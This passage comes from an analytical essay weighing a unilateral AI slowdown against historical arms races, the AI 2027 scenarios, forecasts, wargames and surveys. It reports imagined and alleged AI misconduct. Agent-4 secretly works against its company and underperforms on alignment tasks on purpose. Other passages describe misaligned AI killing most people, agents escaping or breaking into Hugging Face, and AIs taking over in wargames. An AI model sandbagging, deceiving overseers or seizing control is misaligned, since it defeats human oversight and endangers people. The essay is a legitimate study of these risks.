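The size of the lead has no simple effect on how a rival responds. Bidgood and Revill think a rival is more likely to respond when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation. If they are right, Anthropic's hope of negotiating from a large lead may be mistaken. A leader that stopped while still advancing would at least be harder to accuse of having finished its work first.

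The American lead in AI is also much shorter than the nuclear leads were, at roughly six months. The US had an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and a true hydrogen bomb three years before it. A government could therefore wait much longer for an answer in 1950 without risking its lead than it could now.

AI may pose a greater danger to its owner than any of these weapons because, unlike them, it could pursue aims of its own. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back. But danger alone did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Smallpox virus from an open-air test in the early 1970s infected a scientist on a passing ship, who spread it to other people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet leaders hid the cause of the deaths and continued the programme.

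Governments have also tended to limit only the part of a technology that endangers their own people. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which spread radioactive fallout, but kept improving their weapons through underground tests. The US and China might similarly agree to stop AI agents from escaping or attacking infrastructure while still developing stronger models.

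### How writers on AI slowdowns use history

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes the best-known historical case for slowing AI. Grace disputes the idea that a valuable technology is bound to arrive as fast as possible. She lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

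Grace adds that countries with very different cultures have often reached similar limits on technology without a treaty. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies, even though genetic enhancement might make a country more competitive. She thinks countries could limit AI in the same way if people in each came to see that it endangered them. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argues that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the eventual winner may be the AI itself.

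Grace's list of technologies is good evidence that economic pressure can be weaker than people assume. It is much weaker evidence about how a military rival would respond, because most of these technologies offered no quick strategic advantage. The list also includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed on a huge scale, though Grace acknowledges that some of the weapons listed may not be useful.

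In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some genetic engineering experiments. The experiments resumed under safety guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, and AI researchers often cite this as a model. The guidelines worked among civilian scientists who published their research and feared accidents, but had no effect on the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was using the new techniques at the same time to make deadlier germs.

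Grace also describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists kept nuclear research from helping Germany. Journals recorded who had made each discovery first but delayed publishing the details. This slowed the spread of knowledge without slowing the research, much as withholding frontier models would. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

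### How far the choice of cases affects the answer

A writer can choose 1991 to show that restraint works or 1969 to show that it fails. Grace's list has a similar problem. She looked for technologies that people had slowed down, so her list cannot show how often such attempts fail. In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that her proposals for slowing AI differ greatly in kind, and that some are not really about slowing it.

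Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that their three detailed cases, all American or Soviet, support only general hypotheses. Their collection also mentions pledges not to test missiles that destroy satellites. The US made such a pledge in 2022, and more than 30 countries followed, but Russia and China did not. A country's friends may be more willing to copy its restraint than the rivals it is worried about.

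The cases are also too few to give a useful probability. One of the four attempts at restraint in the table led to quick and lasting reciprocity. Even if the four were a random sample of independent cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 81%. Counting the 1958 halt as a success, since both sides kept it for almost three years, changes the range to about 7% to 93%. The cases are not independent, because the collapse of that halt in 1961 helped to persuade American officials not to join the 1985 halt.

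People can study only the races that humanity survived, so the fact that no arms race has yet caused human extinction is weak evidence that the next one won't. The evidence is even weaker if the next race involves a technology that can act by itself.

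## Scenarios, wargames and surveys

There has never been a race to build something that could act on its own, so several groups have tried to work out in detail how one might go. Scenario writers have to fill in steps that a general argument can skip, and in a wargame different people play the opposing sides, so no one person controls them all. Surveys do neither, but they reach many more people. All three methods collect human judgments about a slowdown, and those judgments can share the same mistakes.

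### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its research with a series of AI systems. In September 2027, its safety team suspects that the newest one, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind. After somebody leaks the suspicions, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has a separate ending for each result.

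| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| American lead | Grows from two months to three | Disappears by December 2027, then returns |
| American AI | Misaligned | Obeys the committee |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| First chance of a deal | China offers large concessions and the US refuses | Neither side trusts the other to comply |
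| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A world government that the US controls |

The slowdown is short. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to an older model, from which it builds a more transparent system. By February 2028 it is ahead again, and it has superintelligence in April, roughly five months later than in the race ending. Several things have to go well in those months:

- Researchers catch Agent-4. They notice that it does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. The scenario's authors think it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system.
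- A safer design is good enough. The replacement has to reason in readable English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so a month's work with Agent-4 takes three and a half months.
- Alignment turns out to be solvable in about three months. OpenBrain starts with around ten specialists, brings in several dozen more and later adds hundreds.
- The US has compute in reserve. The president effectively closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.
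- China neither steals the new models nor goes to war, although it considers war. American cyberattacks slow its research by 25% and later by 40%.

If each of these had a 70% chance, to use an invented number, and they were independent, all five would happen only 17% of the time. This shows how much a plausible scenario can depend on several uncertain events all turning out well. It is not an estimate of a slowdown's chances, because a slowdown could also succeed in other ways.

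The compute matters most for the question of slowing down alone. After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much as China, which implies that China has about 10% of the world's total. Without the merger, OpenBrain would have only twice as much as China and might not regain the lead. The merger also removes the domestic competitors that would have overtaken a single company that paused. The ending therefore describes a national project and gives little evidence about what would happen if Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down by itself.

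The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first and follows what seemed most plausible to its authors. The slowdown ending begins at the same point and follows the likeliest way that humans could stay in control. The foreword says this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome. It is therefore evidence that a slowdown could lead to safety, but not that most would. *AI 2027* does favor slowing down at the vote, though it doesn't endorse much of what follows.

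Even in the good ending, the president risks nuclear war by choosing a strategy of "We win, they lose" once OpenBrain is ahead. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if alignment succeeds, power falls by default to a few dozen or so technology executives and officials. He thinks that they would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial", but that the result could fairly be called technofeudalism. Someone who counts permanent rule by a small group as an existential catastrophe might not consider this a success.

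Talks between the US and China fail in both endings. In the race ending, China is three months behind and desperate for a pause, but the Americans see no reason to stop while they are winning. This is a problem for Anthropic's hope of bargaining from a large lead. In the slowdown ending, the two countries are level, and talks fail because neither believes that the available technology could catch the other cheating. The idea that level competitors should agree to cancel the race faces the same obstacle.

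### AI 2040 and what happens without a deal

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two governments agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. The companies reveal everything except their models' weights so that outsiders can check their work. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

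The plan calls for a mutual slowdown, so it supports a unilateral one only to the extent that American restraint would help bring about a deal. Readers also questioned whether a deal could last. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one objected that limits on data centres would not stop researchers from finding and publishing a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. A third pointed out that if both governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly and the other might never find out. Some readers preferred restricting the chip supply to restricting research, and one thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

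*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by visiting fellow Marsh, describes what the group's staff tentatively expect without a deal. Marsh compares four plans, labelled much like Greenblatt's. Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages Chinese projects that will not cooperate, and uses the lead for automated alignment research. Marsh thinks a deal would at least halve existential risk compared with Plan B. Greenblatt's figures of 7% with strong cooperation and 13% without it roughly fit that judgment, though neither author's estimate is based on measurement.

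Marsh's main reason is that Plan B has no good way to end. The US could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China might see either coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal after all, but with far more chips in the world and less trust, which would make compliance harder to check. A unilateral slowdown gives the US more safety research to work with, but the US still faces the same choices once its lead runs out.

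Marsh is also unsure whether strengthening the American position makes a deal more likely, and he reports that the group's members disagree about export controls. A weaker position gives a reluctant China more reason to negotiate, but if both countries already want a deal, better American prospects could persuade Washington that it no longer needs one. He considers a deal the least likely of the four plans.

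### The November 2026 forecasts

A plan that takes a decade is easier to start if the dangerous period is still some years away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the one of them who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

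The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

That was a sharp reversal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July the figure was nearer 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported nearly unchanged forecasts, held with somewhat more confidence. Even the fastest version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

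So the update gives reason to doubt the forecasters' accuracy as well as reason to worry about AI. They have not established why their model was wrong. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The model gives February 2027 if it has to match METR's estimate, and a later date if it also has to match a much smaller speedup in May. These methods are less independent than they look, because much of their evidence comes from a few months at one company.

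Others reacted to the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicts AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. The opinions he collected are not a representative sample, so they do not show how many experts agree with Christiano.

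If the new dates are roughly right, each month of lead matters more. At twice the historical pace, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. A three-month halt also adds proportionally more time for safety work, 8% if the superhuman researcher is three years away and a third if it is nine months away.

Shorter timelines also make it riskier to use up the lead. With three years left, the US could probably regain a lost lead with its larger supply of chips. With nine months left, China might catch up just as AI began to speed up research, and the US might never get ahead again. Shorter timelines therefore increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm of a slowdown, and don't by themselves show whether the US should slow down.

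They do weaken the case for saving the lead until later, because that may be only months away. Racing might not preserve the lead either, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher. They repeat the group's call for a pause.

### Wargames

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players run states such as the US and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in the four years to 2024 found that races tended to destabilise play. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

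This fits the argument that restraint by one side is not enough, but the facilitators influenced what they observed. They decide what happens when a team takes a risk, so a facilitator who expects racing to end badly can make it do so. Their conclusions also rest mainly on their memories of the games, which are weaker evidence than a record of how often teams slowed down and what their rivals did next.

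The research organisation RAND uses a different format, called "Day After AGI". Each exercise starts with an acute crisis for US security or the economy that also signals that AI is about to transform the world (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means and how the US should respond. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

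Such exercises are useful for learning what officials would need to know in a crisis and which powers they would lack. They are less useful for predicting China's response to a slowdown, because the players are there to advise the American government, and any Chinese move comes from the designers or from what Americans imagine Beijing would do. A two-hour exercise also leaves very little time for a rival to decide whether a pause is sincere.

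In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, players represent the US government, China, Europe, the AI companies and the safety community. Another player represents the AI, whose goals may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. Two games with different starting assumptions had opposite results. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and it regarded both extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The AIs won easily, which one player attributed to China having much less leverage than the US.

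Two games are far too few to establish a pattern, and because the rules required one government in each to take the danger seriously, they cannot show whether a real government would. But the contrast between them suggests that Chinese restraint may achieve little if the leading country keeps going, while the US may be able to start a slowdown that others join. That is an argument for the US to act first, though the successful game involved an international pause and so did not test what happens if China refuses.

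The exercises are not independent of the scenarios, either. *AI 2027* says that running them forced its team to make the story more concrete. If a later exercise ends the way the scenario does, the same assumptions may have produced both results.

A better test would repeat the same game many times, with organisers randomly assigning the American side to slow down or keep racing. They could also vary whether the slowdown was public and whether the US asked for anything in return, then count how often the Chinese team followed, continued or accelerated. Suppose 30% of Chinese teams would slow down if the US raced and 60% if it paused. An experiment would need about 40 games with a US pause and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Girven's 52 sessions would be too few even if they had all used one scenario, and they average fewer than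 six per scenario. Ideally the Chinese teams would include people who have advised the Chinese government, since American players may act out American expectations of China.

### Surveys

Most survey questions about the pace of AI leave out what China would do. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023, had 2,778 respondents. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slower rate meant a mutual slowdown. Even without the problem of rivals, slightly more researchers chose a faster rate (about 38%) than a slower one (35%), and 27% chose the current rate.

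Those answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents gave them almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinion may have changed a lot since. The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies suggests that it has changed inside those companies, though the signers were self-selected. The 93% support for a pause in the expert survey was only for a conditional pause, which a person could support while still opposing a US slowdown today.

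The American public is more cautious than the researchers were. In a Gallup poll of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. American rules bind only companies that operate in the US, so the poll comes fairly close to measuring support for unilateral restraint. But respondents did not have to consider China catching up, and people who accept a small delay from safety rules may not accept a six-month halt.

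In a June 2024 poll of about 1,000 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, half wanted the US to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a very powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing requirements. Just 23% wanted the US to build such a system as fast as possible and outpace China. The first option is not a unilateral slowdown, and it sounds attractive partly because it assumes the US can restrain every country, which is unclear.

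A pollster could test how much support for a slowdown depends on Chinese cooperation by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of a question. All three would ask whether American companies should stop training stronger models for six months. One would say that China had agreed to stop too, another that China would continue, and the third that nobody knew what China would do. Asking AI researchers and security experts as well would show whether they disagree about the danger of AI or about China.

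### Where the methods agree

The scenarios and wargames both favour a deal over either country acting alone, and the public polls show that many Americans would accept some loss of speed for safety. The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI Futures Project wrote both scenarios and designed one of the games, and people who join an AI wargame probably take the technology more seriously than most officials do. The results of the 2023 survey of researchers also partly conflict with these findings.

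None of the three methods measures how a slowdown would change the risk. In a scenario, the authors decide whether three months is enough to align an AI. In a wargame, the rules or facilitators determine this, and in a survey, each respondent guesses. Wargames could still provide useful evidence about how people behave when a rival slows down, but even 80 well-designed games would not show whether American researchers would use the slowdown to make their AI safe.
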